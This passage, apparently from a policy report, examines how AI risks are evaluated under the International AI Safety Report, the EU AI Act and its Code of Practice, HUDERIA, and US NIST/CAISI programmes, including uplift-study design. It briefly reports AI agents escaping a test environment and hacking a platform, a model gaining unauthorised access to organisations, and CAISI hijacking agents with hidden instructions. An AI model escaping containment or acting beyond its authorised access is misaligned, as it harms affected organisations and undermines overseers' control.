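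The categories differ more in what a test can lead to. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra protection because of results from tests for help with weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI could not rule out that their models would help novices, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk. All three companies had published frameworks that connect such results to safeguards. These cases reach the decision level on the five-level scale. The labour and autonomy sections describe no release that a company changed because of a finding about jobs or dependence.

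Part of the reason is that a company can hold back a model that gives dangerous advice, but no single company could prevent unemployment among young translators by keeping one model off the market. That unemployment would come from many products and thousands of employers' decisions. Bengio and colleagues accept that layered defences address accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, but "may play less of a role in managing systemic risks". For workers, they discuss slower deployment and AI that complements people instead of replacing them. They warn that it is hard to predict whether a given system will complement or replace workers, and that studies of retraining, the usual proposal, show mixed results.

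This explanation works less well for emotional dependence. One company designs a companion app, sees how people use it and can change it quickly. It could decide in advance to alter the product if more than a certain share of users showed signs of dependence, much as developers set thresholds for help with weapons. OpenAI's figures suggest that such monitoring is possible. But the safeguards in the autonomy section are mostly for users and their employers to carry out, such as "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether staff notice when AI is wrong.

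The chapter on risk management lists field testing among its methods, along with benchmarks, audits and red teaming. These methods are intended for many types of risk. But the largest table on making society more resilient has rows for biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks, AI-generated media and general measures, and none for jobs or autonomy. Unemployment insurance and lifelong learning appear only in the accompanying text.

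### Whether systemic risk needs a category of its own

A reader who takes the sociotechnical view, in which harm always depends on people and institutions as well as technology, might object to a separate category for social causes. Such a category implies that the other risks are technical and that social factors affect them only afterwards. The glossary encourages this reading by contrasting systemic risks with those that come "directly from AI capabilities".

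The sections on malicious use and malfunctions do not support it, though. Bengio and colleagues note that someone trying to make biological weapons still needs equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. They explain that companies defending themselves against hackers adopt AI tools more slowly than the hackers do, because the companies have no standard way to check the tools' quality. In the section on reliability, they say that users' readiness to trust confident answers helps make AI errors distinctive. This readiness is automation bias, which they treat as a systemic risk later in the same chapter.

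The International AI Safety Report also treats loss of control as a danger that depends partly on what an AI system is connected to, what its operators allow it to do, and whether competition pushes companies to skimp on safeguards. Its account covers only systems that actively escape control. If people gradually hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back, the result could be much the same, but that possibility belongs partly to the section on autonomy.

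The report cites the experiment on writing with AI suggestions twice, first under malicious use as a measure of how well AI can manipulate people, and later under systemic risks as evidence of automation bias. This shows how thin the boundary between the two categories is. The difference is whether somebody meant the suggestions to mislead, which may matter little to a person whose opinion has shifted by 13 points. Bengio and colleagues say that their categories overlap. They also write, in the section on resilience, that risks come from a model's interactions with people, organisations and institutions as well as from the model itself.

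The International AI Safety Report does not treat most risks as purely technical, but how it classifies a risk can affect who feels responsible for it. Classifying overreliance as a malfunction makes the developer the obvious party to fix it, perhaps by making the model express doubt, whereas classifying it as a systemic risk shifts the remedies to schools, employers and governments. The 2025 report created the reverse problem by classifying bias as a malfunction, which called for technical corrections to models, although NIST had pointed out in 2022 that much bias begins in the rules and habits of institutions.

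Keeping the category also has practical advantages. Without it, labour market effects might have had no place in a report about AI safety, since a junior translator can lose work without any system malfunctioning or anyone misusing one. Arranging the report by cause of harm would be more faithful to the sociotechnical view, but it would make it harder for a minister to find what is known about cyberattacks.

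The report's thin coverage of some topics is defensible because a review is limited to the studies that exist. Weidinger and colleagues found few evaluations beyond capability in 2023, and two years later Bengio and colleagues still had little long-term research on AI companions and no agreed way to measure autonomy. Filling these gaps with confident claims would have made the report worse.

The amount of available evidence does not adequately explain which risks the International AI Safety Report covers. The January 2025 edition listed biased outputs and privacy violations among harms that were already "well established", but the 2026 edition left both out of its scope. It kept a long section on loss of control, which it describes as a set of hypothesised scenarios. Experts disagree widely on how likely these are. It is reasonable to study a severe risk before the evidence is in, as the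 report argues, but this means that its subjects were chosen by judgment and not by the number of studies available.

A review can also affect which studies get done. Each risk section in the 2026 report has a passage on evidence gaps, and the passages on jobs and autonomy are specific enough for a funder to act on: records of who uses AI in which occupation, independent access to chatbot conversations, and research that follows the same users for years. Statistical offices could collect the occupational records by adding a few questions to the labour force surveys they already run. Companies hold the conversations and have little reason to share them unless someone with authority over them asks.

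## 2024–2026: European rules on systemic risk and on impact

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, entered into force in August 2024. Since August 2026, it has allowed the European Commission to demand information from companies that develop general-purpose AI. The Act's definition of "systemic risk" largely determines how much the Commission can learn about effects such as job losses or emotional dependence.

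The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) reprints this definition, Article 3(65). A risk has to meet all of these conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
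- It can spread at scale along the value chain, for example from a model to the products that other companies build on it.

Under the Act, a systemic risk must come from a model's capabilities, whereas the glossary of the International AI Safety Report excludes risks that come directly from capabilities. A model that could teach a novice to make nerve gas poses a systemic risk under the Act, but the report would class the danger as malicious use. The report would class a fall in openings for junior translators as a systemic risk. A developer could argue that this is not a systemic risk under the Act, because cheaper and weaker models also reduce translators' work.

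Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (ai-act-law.eu). Developers can contest this (EY, 2025), and the Commission can also classify models below the threshold as systemic risks because of their capabilities or impact. A companion app with millions of teenage users could therefore run on a small model that is not treated as a systemic risk unless the Commission classifies it as one.

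The developer of a classified model, whom the Act calls its provider, has four extra duties under Article 55:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including red teaming;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

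The article names only one kind of test, red teaming. The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts led the drafting, and Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the Act.

### Four risks to assess and a longer list to consider

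Before putting a model on the market, every signatory must assess four named risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation comes closest to a societal risk. It covers strategically distorting what large populations or powerful decision-makers do or believe.

When signatories look for other risks, they must also draw on a longer list of examples, such as public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power. But they have to analyse a risk from this list only if they conclude that it meets the Act's definition.

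Signatories must run "state-of-the-art" model evaluations for each risk they identify. The Code's examples include question sets, benchmarks, red teaming, simulations and uplift studies, but not field testing. A provider may therefore recruit participants but does not have to. Signatories must also ensure external validity, which in the Code means that results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. This definition does not cover users' behaviour.

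Users and affected people have a larger role in the rest of the process. For background research, the Code suggests interviews, surveys and community consultations about how models affect people, including vulnerable groups. After release, signatories must monitor the model, including in their own products, but they can largely choose their methods. The Code's suggestions include user feedback and frequent talks with affected groups.

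The rules on outside assessors are stricter. Independent evaluators, as well as the provider's own staff, must test the model for each identified risk, and the Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. After release, the provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These rules go considerably further than the voluntary access that UK AISI had to rely on.

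A provider can do without outside evaluators only if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified, or if the new model is similar to one that already counts as safe. Any model on the market before 10 July 2025 can serve as the comparison if the provider knows it well enough and nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. To qualify, evaluators need both expertise in the risk and experience evaluating models. A clinical psychologist working alone would probably not qualify to study emotional dependence, but a team of psychologists and engineers could.

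### Emotional dependence under the Code

Emotional dependence, which a company can probably monitor, is a good test of the longer list, for example when a provider is about to release a new model for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

The list includes public mental health, so the provider has to consider dependence. It must also consider what it learned from monitoring earlier models and any relevant warnings from the AI Office or the Act's scientific panel.

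The provider then compares the risk with the definition. A popular chatbot easily reaches enough people, and dependence can spread through every companion app built on the model. But the risk may not be specific to high-impact capabilities, since people also become attached to apps that run on much weaker models. The AI Office could reply that better memory and more persuasive conversation make attachment stronger. Under the Code, the fact that a risk grows with capability counts in favour of calling it systemic, but the risk must still be specific to the most advanced capabilities.

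If the provider decides that dependence does not meet the definition, the Code does not require it to test for dependence. The provider must still report to the AI Office how it identified risks. The AI Office must keep that information confidential where the law requires, so users may never find out that the provider considered dependence and ruled it out.

If the provider decides that dependence qualifies as a systemic risk, it must write scenarios, evaluate the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and monitor the model after release. It could still try to evaluate the model without human participants by having a second model play a lonely user. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients were a poor substitute for real ones, so the AI Office would have grounds to ask whether this method was appropriate.

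The provider also has to set a limit in advance. For the four named risks, the limits must include measurable levels of model capability. For dependence, the provider could choose a measure closer to the harm, such as the share of users who show signs of it. The provider may release the model only if it finds the risk acceptable by the standard it has set.

Dependence might count as harmful manipulation, which every signatory must assess, if a chatbot deliberately made users feel guilty for leaving. Dependence on a chatbot that is simply pleasant company is harder to fit into the definition, which centres on strategic distortion.

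A provider therefore has to test for dependence only after it has itself classified dependence as a systemic risk. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter favoured a narrow reading. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, is for developers that want to address "potential catastrophic risks", a phrase few companies would use for attachment to a chatbot.

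### Assessments that start from the place of use

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. On 28 November 2024, its Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The HUDERIA document, *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), describes a "socio-technical approach" that treats every aspect of a system's life cycle as "affected by the interconnected relationship of technology, human choices, and social structures".

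Consider a city that wants software to rank applications for social housing. HUDERIA has four elements, which the city could apply as follows.

1. **Context-based risk analysis.** The city records what the software is for, whom it could affect, whether local housing policy has a history of discrimination, and how far staff can overrule the ranking. It also makes an initial judgment on whether AI suits the problem at all.
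2. **Stakeholder engagement.** It asks applicants and tenants' groups what could go wrong, and checks its own list of harms against their answers.
3. **Risk and impact assessment.** It rates each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. The city can correct a clerical error, but it can't undo a winter that a family spent without a home.
4. **Mitigation plan.** It decides how to prevent or repair the harm, gives people a way to seek a remedy, and reviews the assessment as conditions change.

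This is closer to the sociotechnical view than anything in Article 55, but the city could complete the exercise without testing the software. Applicants might point out that some of them don't have the fixed address the form requires, though they could not tell the city how often its staff would follow a wrong ranking. To find that out, the city would need a trial with housing officers, like the one described earlier for the hiring tool.

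HUDERIA is also not binding, and the city may use only the parts it chooses. The committee adopted the method without the detailed resources for the context analysis, which it planned to complete in 2025. They appeared in an edition that the Council of Europe (2026) printed in February.

The EU has a binding counterpart, the fundamental rights impact assessment required by Article 27 of the AI Act. The requirement applies to public bodies and some private companies that deploy high-risk systems. Before using its software, the city would have to describe how and how often it will use it, which groups the software could affect and harm, how staff will supervise it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. It would then notify the market surveillance authority, the national body responsible for enforcement.

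Article 27 does not require the city to consult applicants or run a trial. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) includes a section on participation, but this is advice for researchers, not official EU guidance.

The official questionnaire is still a draft, and comments are open until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The AI Office also invited deployers, who will have to fill in the questionnaire, to try it on one of their own systems. Article 27 does not require a comparable trial of the AI system itself.

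| | Article 55 and the Code | Fundamental rights impact assessment | HUDERIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Providers of the most capable models | Public bodies and some companies that use high-risk systems | Any organisation that chooses to |
| Starting point | What the model can do | A planned use | The setting and the people affected |
| Required test | Model evaluation for each identified risk, with or without participants | None | None |
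| Status in December 2026 | Article 55 in force; Code voluntary | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Voluntary |

### The duties in force and their enforcement

The gap between the model rules and the rules on use widened in 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives the timetable. The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. In December 2026, the city could still introduce its ranking software without an Article 27 assessment, though other laws, such as data protection law, might require a different one.

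Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office used its powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

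Later requests concerned two incidents from the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used".

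In November, the Commission asked for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, the changes the companies had made to their risk assessments, and the reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These subjects fit the named risks of cyberattack and loss of control. The published accounts mention no question about mental health or discrimination.

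Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. It may not, because, as the IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* describes, it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. An agent can still do damage during a test. Signatories to the Code also assess risk during development, but a voluntary code cannot extend the scope of the law.

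On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month. The AI Office had therefore used its power to demand information, but the Commission had not announced a fine, a recall or a restriction on any model. Article 55 is a duty with penalties on the five-level scale of adoption, but the public record does not yet show a decision that depended on a test.

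### For and against duties on models

Practicality is a strong reason for attaching duties to models. The chairs of the Code drafted it assuming that the systemic risk rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. A regulator can keep track of each one, and when a dangerous capability turns up, it is clear who has to act. Deployers number in the thousands, and national authorities would have to supervise most of them. By March 2026, more than seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance.

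Developers also have the access needed to test a model with its safeguards removed and to check whether it could help someone make a weapon, which a housing office cannot do. One fix by the developer can protect every product built on the model. For dangers such as help with weapons, testing the housing software in use would add little.

These advantages disappear when harm depends mainly on how people use a model. For instance, more testing of the models' medical knowledge would not have helped the participants in the study by Bean and colleagues. That knowledge was not specific to the most advanced models, so a provider could leave the problem out of its systemic risk assessment.

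Training compute is a poor guide to such harm as well. The chairs warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and suggested raising the threshold or adding other criteria. A higher threshold would keep the number of providers manageable, but it would also exempt some widely used models from the duties. Lawmakers had expected to revise the figure. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for supplementing it with benchmarks and indicators of capability, which would measure models better but would not measure how they are used.

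Another objection is that providers do much of the assessment themselves. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and two other organisations say the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and call for the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The chairs had wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. When enforcement began, the Office's evaluation unit had 36, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

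Besides imposing duties on model developers, the Act leaves the study of use to organisations closer to the users, as Weidinger and colleagues had proposed. This could work reasonably well for the housing software once Article 27 applies, but it leaves a gap for companion chatbots. Their developers may conclude that dependence is not a systemic risk. Deployers don't have to assess the effect on fundamental rights either, because keeping someone company is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

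The Act's Advisory Forum discussed AI companions as a possible subject for its work in November 2026. The AI Office could narrow the gap sooner, because the Code's signatories have agreed to interpret it in line with the Office's guidance. If the Office stated that dependence can be specific to high-impact capabilities, providers would find it much harder to avoid testing for dependence, though they could still argue for a test without human participants.

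## 2025–2026: American testing after the change of policy

In its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework.

By early December 2026, NIST had not published the revision. In a notice above the text of *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), NIST repeats the order and says that a new version is in progress. In March, NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as future work in slides for its advisory committee, and none of the 20 items on its AI news page on 5 December announces it. Version 1.0 is therefore still current, including its description of AI systems as "inherently socio-technical in nature".

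NIST could carry out the order without changing that sentence. The passage most likely to be cut is probably Govern 3, which concerns diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce. It recommends that a team varied in discipline, experience and demographics inform decisions about which risks to measure. If NIST deleted all of it, a hospital would have one less reason to let nurses help choose the tests for a new AI system, though the framework would still describe such systems as sociotechnical.

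Although the administration had dropped some terms for social harms, the Action Plan asks NIST to bring together public, private and academic groups in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture, and to measure how much AI increases productivity "at realistic tasks". This measurement requires people to do the tasks, so it needs much the same methods as a study of social harms. In March 2026, NIST was designing pilot projects in manufacturing and cybersecurity.

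### Three names for one centre

In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed US AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the centre's focus on security and model evaluation and urged lawmakers to give it enough resources and authority.

An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents. CAISI then changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The National Institutes of Health notice *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) applies the existing legal definition of AI to the new term, so a simple program that ranks loan applications can count as super intelligence.

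| Name | Published priorities |
|---|---|
| US AISI, until June 2025 | The science of AI safety, good practice, and support for organisations working on safety; first guidelines on deliberate misuse |
| CAISI, until autumn 2026 | Adoption of American AI at home and abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries |
| CAISSI, since autumn 2026 | Voluntary standards and agreements with developers; tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks; assessment of adversaries' systems; resistance to "burdensome" foreign regulation |

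Testing changed less than the names suggest, because US AISI had also started with misuse. None of the three sets of priorities mentions patients, employees or other users. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre concentrates on "demonstrable risks" when it tests for threats to national security. Harm that a laboratory can show in a few weeks is more likely to meet that criterion than harm that builds up over years of use, such as the loss of a professional skill.

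In March 2026, CAISI described four kinds of evaluation: general capabilities such as mathematics and software engineering, dangerous capabilities, Chinese models, and the security of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software. For the agent tests, its staff built an imitation of Google's office software and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files. They then tried to hijack agents, for example by hiding malicious instructions in material the agents would read.

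This setting is much closer to an office than a list of questions is, but it has no employees. In a real office, an employee might notice that an agent is about to email a client list to a stranger, or might approve the message without reading it. CAISI's test can establish how easily an attacker takes over the agent, but how often the attack would succeed in a company also depends on the staff, their workload and the rules about what an agent may do alone.

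CAISI's test results could reach government and industry decision-makers in several ways. The centre chaired a task force on national security testing with members from the Energy Department, the National Security Agency and other bodies. It also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, evaluate AI during procurement. By June 2026, CAISI had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for tests before and after release, as CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports.

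Outsiders can see little of what happens along these routes. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that on 3 August the White House completed a framework for evaluating advanced models, but did not release the document, the metrics or a starting date. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that a lawsuit a month later challenged federal agencies over how little they had disclosed about such tests. Because the document has not been released, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework calls for any tests with users.

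### Benchmarks and sealed data

On 30 January 2026, NIST's CAISI released a draft guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. It covers three stages: setting an objective and choosing a benchmark, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The centre says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that the guide is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems at developers, deployers or outside evaluators.

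This advice covers model-centric testing, which CAISI wrote "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". CAISI recommended it especially where time, expertise or money is short, and promised guidelines on other methods. According to Executive Gov, a news site on federal contracting, the draft describes benchmarks as best suited to structured, stable tasks and weaker for evaluations in which people take part.

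This starting point is reasonable because far more organisations run benchmarks than run user studies, and many run them badly. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman on CAISI's research blog, gives the example of developers who claim that a model can reason mathematically when they have measured only how often it answers a set of problems correctly. Some reports also leave out any estimate of uncertainty. Better benchmarking and reporting would help a hospital choose between two models, even if it still needed to study its doctors afterwards.

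The same post has a section on measurement "in the field", which lists open questions rather than tests. The questions would fit easily into NIST's 2022 documents, though Keller and colleagues do not use the word "sociotechnical". They ask how well tests before release predict effects afterwards, how to measure changes in people's lives over time, and how to involve users and the public, whom most evaluators leave out. Stevie Bergman, who co-wrote the post, also co-wrote the three-layer proposal by Weidinger and colleagues, so at least one of the people who developed the sociotechnical view was working at CAISI under the new policy.

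NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which also runs ARIA, launched the agency's second model-centric project, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. Developers train models on text and images from the internet, so a model's training data may already include the questions in a public benchmark. NIST therefore keeps the test data sealed and runs the models itself.

Participants can join as data providers or model providers. A data provider submits a task and a dataset that nobody else can access, and learns how leading models perform. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first three tasks involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme started with results from a single model, but in its road map NIST (2026) aims to reach hundreds of tests over four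 phases.

The data track brings in some of the context that ordinary benchmarks lack. A fire service could submit its own aerial photographs, taken through smoke and in poor light, and find out which model best identifies blocked roads. But as with other benchmarks, it would not learn whether a dispatcher under pressure would trust a wrong answer.

For buyers, however, the new programme has an advantage over ARIA. NIST will publish a leaderboard that names each model and gives its scores with their uncertainty, whereas it identified the three published ARIA examples only by letters. A fire service could use the leaderboard to choose a product, so the new programme may influence more purchases than ARIA even though, unlike ARIA, it tests without users.

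### Evaluations that organisations design themselves

In August 2026, NIST released a draft with a much wider scope. It applies to every kind of AI system, from statistical models to agents, and gives organisations a method for designing their own test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST calls the result a "TEVV-Athlon", a single assessment made up of several events, like a decathlon.

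NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) uses "Events" and "Tools" to produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts an organisation wants to measure. The method has four stages. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, an organisation first sets out its objectives and organises the evaluation around them, and only then defines and constructs the measurements, carries them out and interprets the evidence. The draft includes one complete example and practical guidance.

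The retailer with the hiring tool could begin with the objective of filling shop jobs faster without losing good applicants. One event could be a session in which store managers draw up shortlists. A record of how often they overrule the ranking would provide data on whether they rely on it too much. The method also allows the retailer to add an ordinary benchmark.

This approach should discourage starting with whatever benchmark is at hand. An article in Corporate Compliance Insights describes organisations that had become very good at proving they had completed an assessment, without showing that they had assessed the right risk. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) also contrasts the method with "one-size-fits-all tests".

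The drawback is that the organisation picks the objectives. NIST's summary mentions minimising negative impacts, but a retailer that cares only about speed could run a well-organised TEVV-Athlon without involving any rejected applicants. The ACLU had raised the same problem in 2022, when it asked for affected people to have a say in which risks an organisation measures. Also, if two vendors each design a test around their own goals, a customer cannot compare the results directly, as it could with scores from the AI Technology Evaluation.

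Jensen, Przybocki and colleagues at NIST, several of whom had worked on the pilot, published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* on 18 September 2026. It sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation and matters mainly because it changes who does the testing. In 2024, NIST recruited the participants, paid for the annotation and calculated the scores. By March 2026, it described ARIA as a source of resources for organisations that want to evaluate their own systems, and in December it mentioned no second round of ARIA tests on its news page.

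A hospital that follows the manual could recruit its own patients, who would be more suitable testers than volunteers from the federal government. But the hospital would also have to find red teamers, field testers and annotators, and then publish unflattering results about a product it might already have bought. On the five-level scale of adoption, ARIA moved from a test that NIST ran to one that it recommends to others. This will lead to more testing with people only if enough organisations follow the recommendation.

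### How an uplift study works

CAISSI took up a different way of testing with people. On 24 November 2026, it released a draft called *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, and it invited comments until 22 February 2027 in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot helps beginners plan a difficult laboratory procedure. They recruit 110 people and randomly assign half to use the chatbot and half to use only a search engine. Everyone gets the same task and time limit. Experts then grade the plans without knowing who had the chatbot. If 45% of the chatbot group and 30% of the control group produce a workable plan, the estimated uplift is 15 percentage points.

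Nobody can do the task for the first time both with and without the chatbot, so the researchers randomly assigned people to two groups, which makes the groups similar on average. With 55 people in each group, chance still has a large effect. The standard error of the difference is √(0.45 × 0.55/55 + 0.30 × 0.70/55), or about 9 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly −3 to 33 points. The chatbot may make no difference or may more than double the success rate, so a developer who reported only "no significant uplift" would be giving false reassurance.

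The example uses 110 people because that was the median size of the studies discussed in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026). In July and August 2025, the team, led from the American research institute RAND, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The interviews covered 16 studies, which ranged from fewer than 20 participants to almost 5,000. Six were about biology or biological risk, and seven looked at how far AI could help someone cause serious harm.

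The practitioners described nine difficulties. Their main suggestions appear in the last column.

| Difficulty | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The task covers only some routes to a result | A study finds no uplift on one route to a weapon and leaves the others untested | Share libraries of tasks; measure separate steps |
| It is unclear what "without AI" means | Programmers already had automatic code completion before they had chatbots | Agree on standard control conditions |
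| The right participants are scarce | Law students stand in for lawyers, and students for attackers | State whom the participants represent |
| People differ in their skill with AI | A beginner fails today but might succeed after six months of practice | Measure skill first and balance it across groups |
| The model changes during the study | It starts to refuse requests that it used to answer | Have the developer keep one version available |
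| The groups affect each other | People in the control group secretly use a chatbot | Lend restricted laptops; let people admit it without penalty |
| Participants know they have AI | Their expectations affect how they work | Keep graders from knowing who had AI |
| Reports omit the method | Readers can't tell whether people had a day or a week | Secure the right to publish in the contract |
| Results go out of date | Users and freely available models both improve | State which model, users and period the result covers |

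Paskov and colleagues consider only one of these difficulties specific to language models, which is that the model may change during the study. Researchers running a drug trial can rely on the pill staying the same. One practitioner preparing a cybersecurity study saw a public model begin to refuse more requests and could no longer get the earlier version. If such an update reaches every participant at once, the study still measures the effect of a changing product over that period, but if it reaches only some of them, the groups may no longer be comparable.

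Making a study more realistic tends to make these problems worse. In a two-hour laboratory session, the model will probably stay the same and supervisors can watch the control group. Over three months in an office, people exchange tips, the developer updates the model, and staff in the control group use AI on their phones. A tester who takes the sociotechnical view prefers the office study, but has to accept a less certain estimate of the AI's own effect.

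Timing also limits how useful uplift studies are for release decisions. One practitioner distinguished between how well people can use a model today and how well they could use it a few years after release, with more practice. An uplift study measures the first, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know the second. Repeating the study later is slow and expensive because each repeat needs new participants.

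A cheaper option is to study products as they are gradually released. Companies often cannot give a new tool to everyone at once, so researchers could compare customers who receive it in March with those who have to wait until June, observing real users doing real work. The comparison is fair only if the order of release depends on something like server capacity rather than on which customers are most eager, and the results come too late to inform the first release.

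These findings come from a small group of mostly American academics and researchers at independent institutes. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, although companies run some of the studies that release decisions depend on. For commercial or security reasons, three of the 16 studies were never expected to be published, so outsiders cannot check how they dealt with the nine difficulties.

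### Whether one narrow outcome is enough

An uplift study differs from model-centric testing because the result depends on what people ask, what they understand and when they give up. It belongs to the human interaction layer in Weidinger and colleagues' scheme. Yet many of these studies reduce their results to a single number, such as the share of participants who completed a task.

A study of whether a model helps beginners with a dangerous procedure arguably should not be called "sociotechnical", because the beginners are there mainly to measure the model. The researchers have set the task, removed colleagues and supervisors, and decided in advance which effect counts. An institution could run dozens of these experiments and learn nothing about how a laboratory, school or employment office changes once people there start using AI.

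But a study can measure a narrow outcome without being less sociotechnical. Bean and colleagues scored only two things in their study of medical chatbots, but the task resembled ordinary use. They also kept the conversations, so they could look for the cause of the poor scores.

The bigger danger is that a single outcome can be misleading. A trial that measures only how many scans doctors read per hour with AI support might show a large uplift and miss the kind of skill loss among clinicians that the International AI Safety Report describes. To catch such effects, researchers have to measure skill as well as output and run the trial for longer.

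An uplift study can therefore count as a sociotechnical test of the one interaction it covers, provided that the task and participants resemble those in real use. It provides little information about institutions. Such a study may be enough to assess misuse, because a regulator deciding on safeguards mostly needs to know whether the model makes an attack easier, but it is usually too limited to assess effects on workplaces. NIST has shown interest in workplace studies too, saying in March 2026 that an agreement with the non-profit OpenMined would inform advice on measuring "workforce or productivity uplift and other impacts".

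### CIRCLE: the method continues outside government

Reva Schwartz, who had led ARIA, continued to develop this kind of evaluation after leaving NIST. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), a paper for a 2026 conference, proposes a method that starts with the people a system will affect. Rumman Chowdhury is one of the co-authors.

Schwartz and colleagues divide the effects of AI into three kinds. Primary effects are a model's outputs, secondary effects are changes in what people do, and tertiary effects are longer-term results such as productivity. They argue that current tests treat differences between users as noise. They consider these differences, which explain why a model with good scores succeeds in one workplace and fails in another, the most useful information.

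CIRCLE takes its name from its six stages, each of which ends with a document that the next one uses. The running example is a school considering a chatbot for its classrooms.

1. **Contextualize.** Evaluators ask school leaders, teachers and the community what they hope for and fear. One fear is over-reliance, which the evaluators define as teachers and students deferring their own judgment to the chatbot. They record this in a context brief.
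2. **Identify.** They turn the fear into something observable, such as whether teachers check the chatbot's material less carefully, and write a plan for testing it.
3. **Represent.** People use the chatbot in realistic scenarios, following an execution plan that specifies who takes part and how.
4. **Compare.** Evaluators combine the conversations with participants' own accounts and relate the results to the original fear in a findings report.
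5. **Learn.** They explain the results to the school in a form that it can act on.
6. **Extend.** The school follows a monitoring plan to find out whether its safeguards work and whether conditions have changed.

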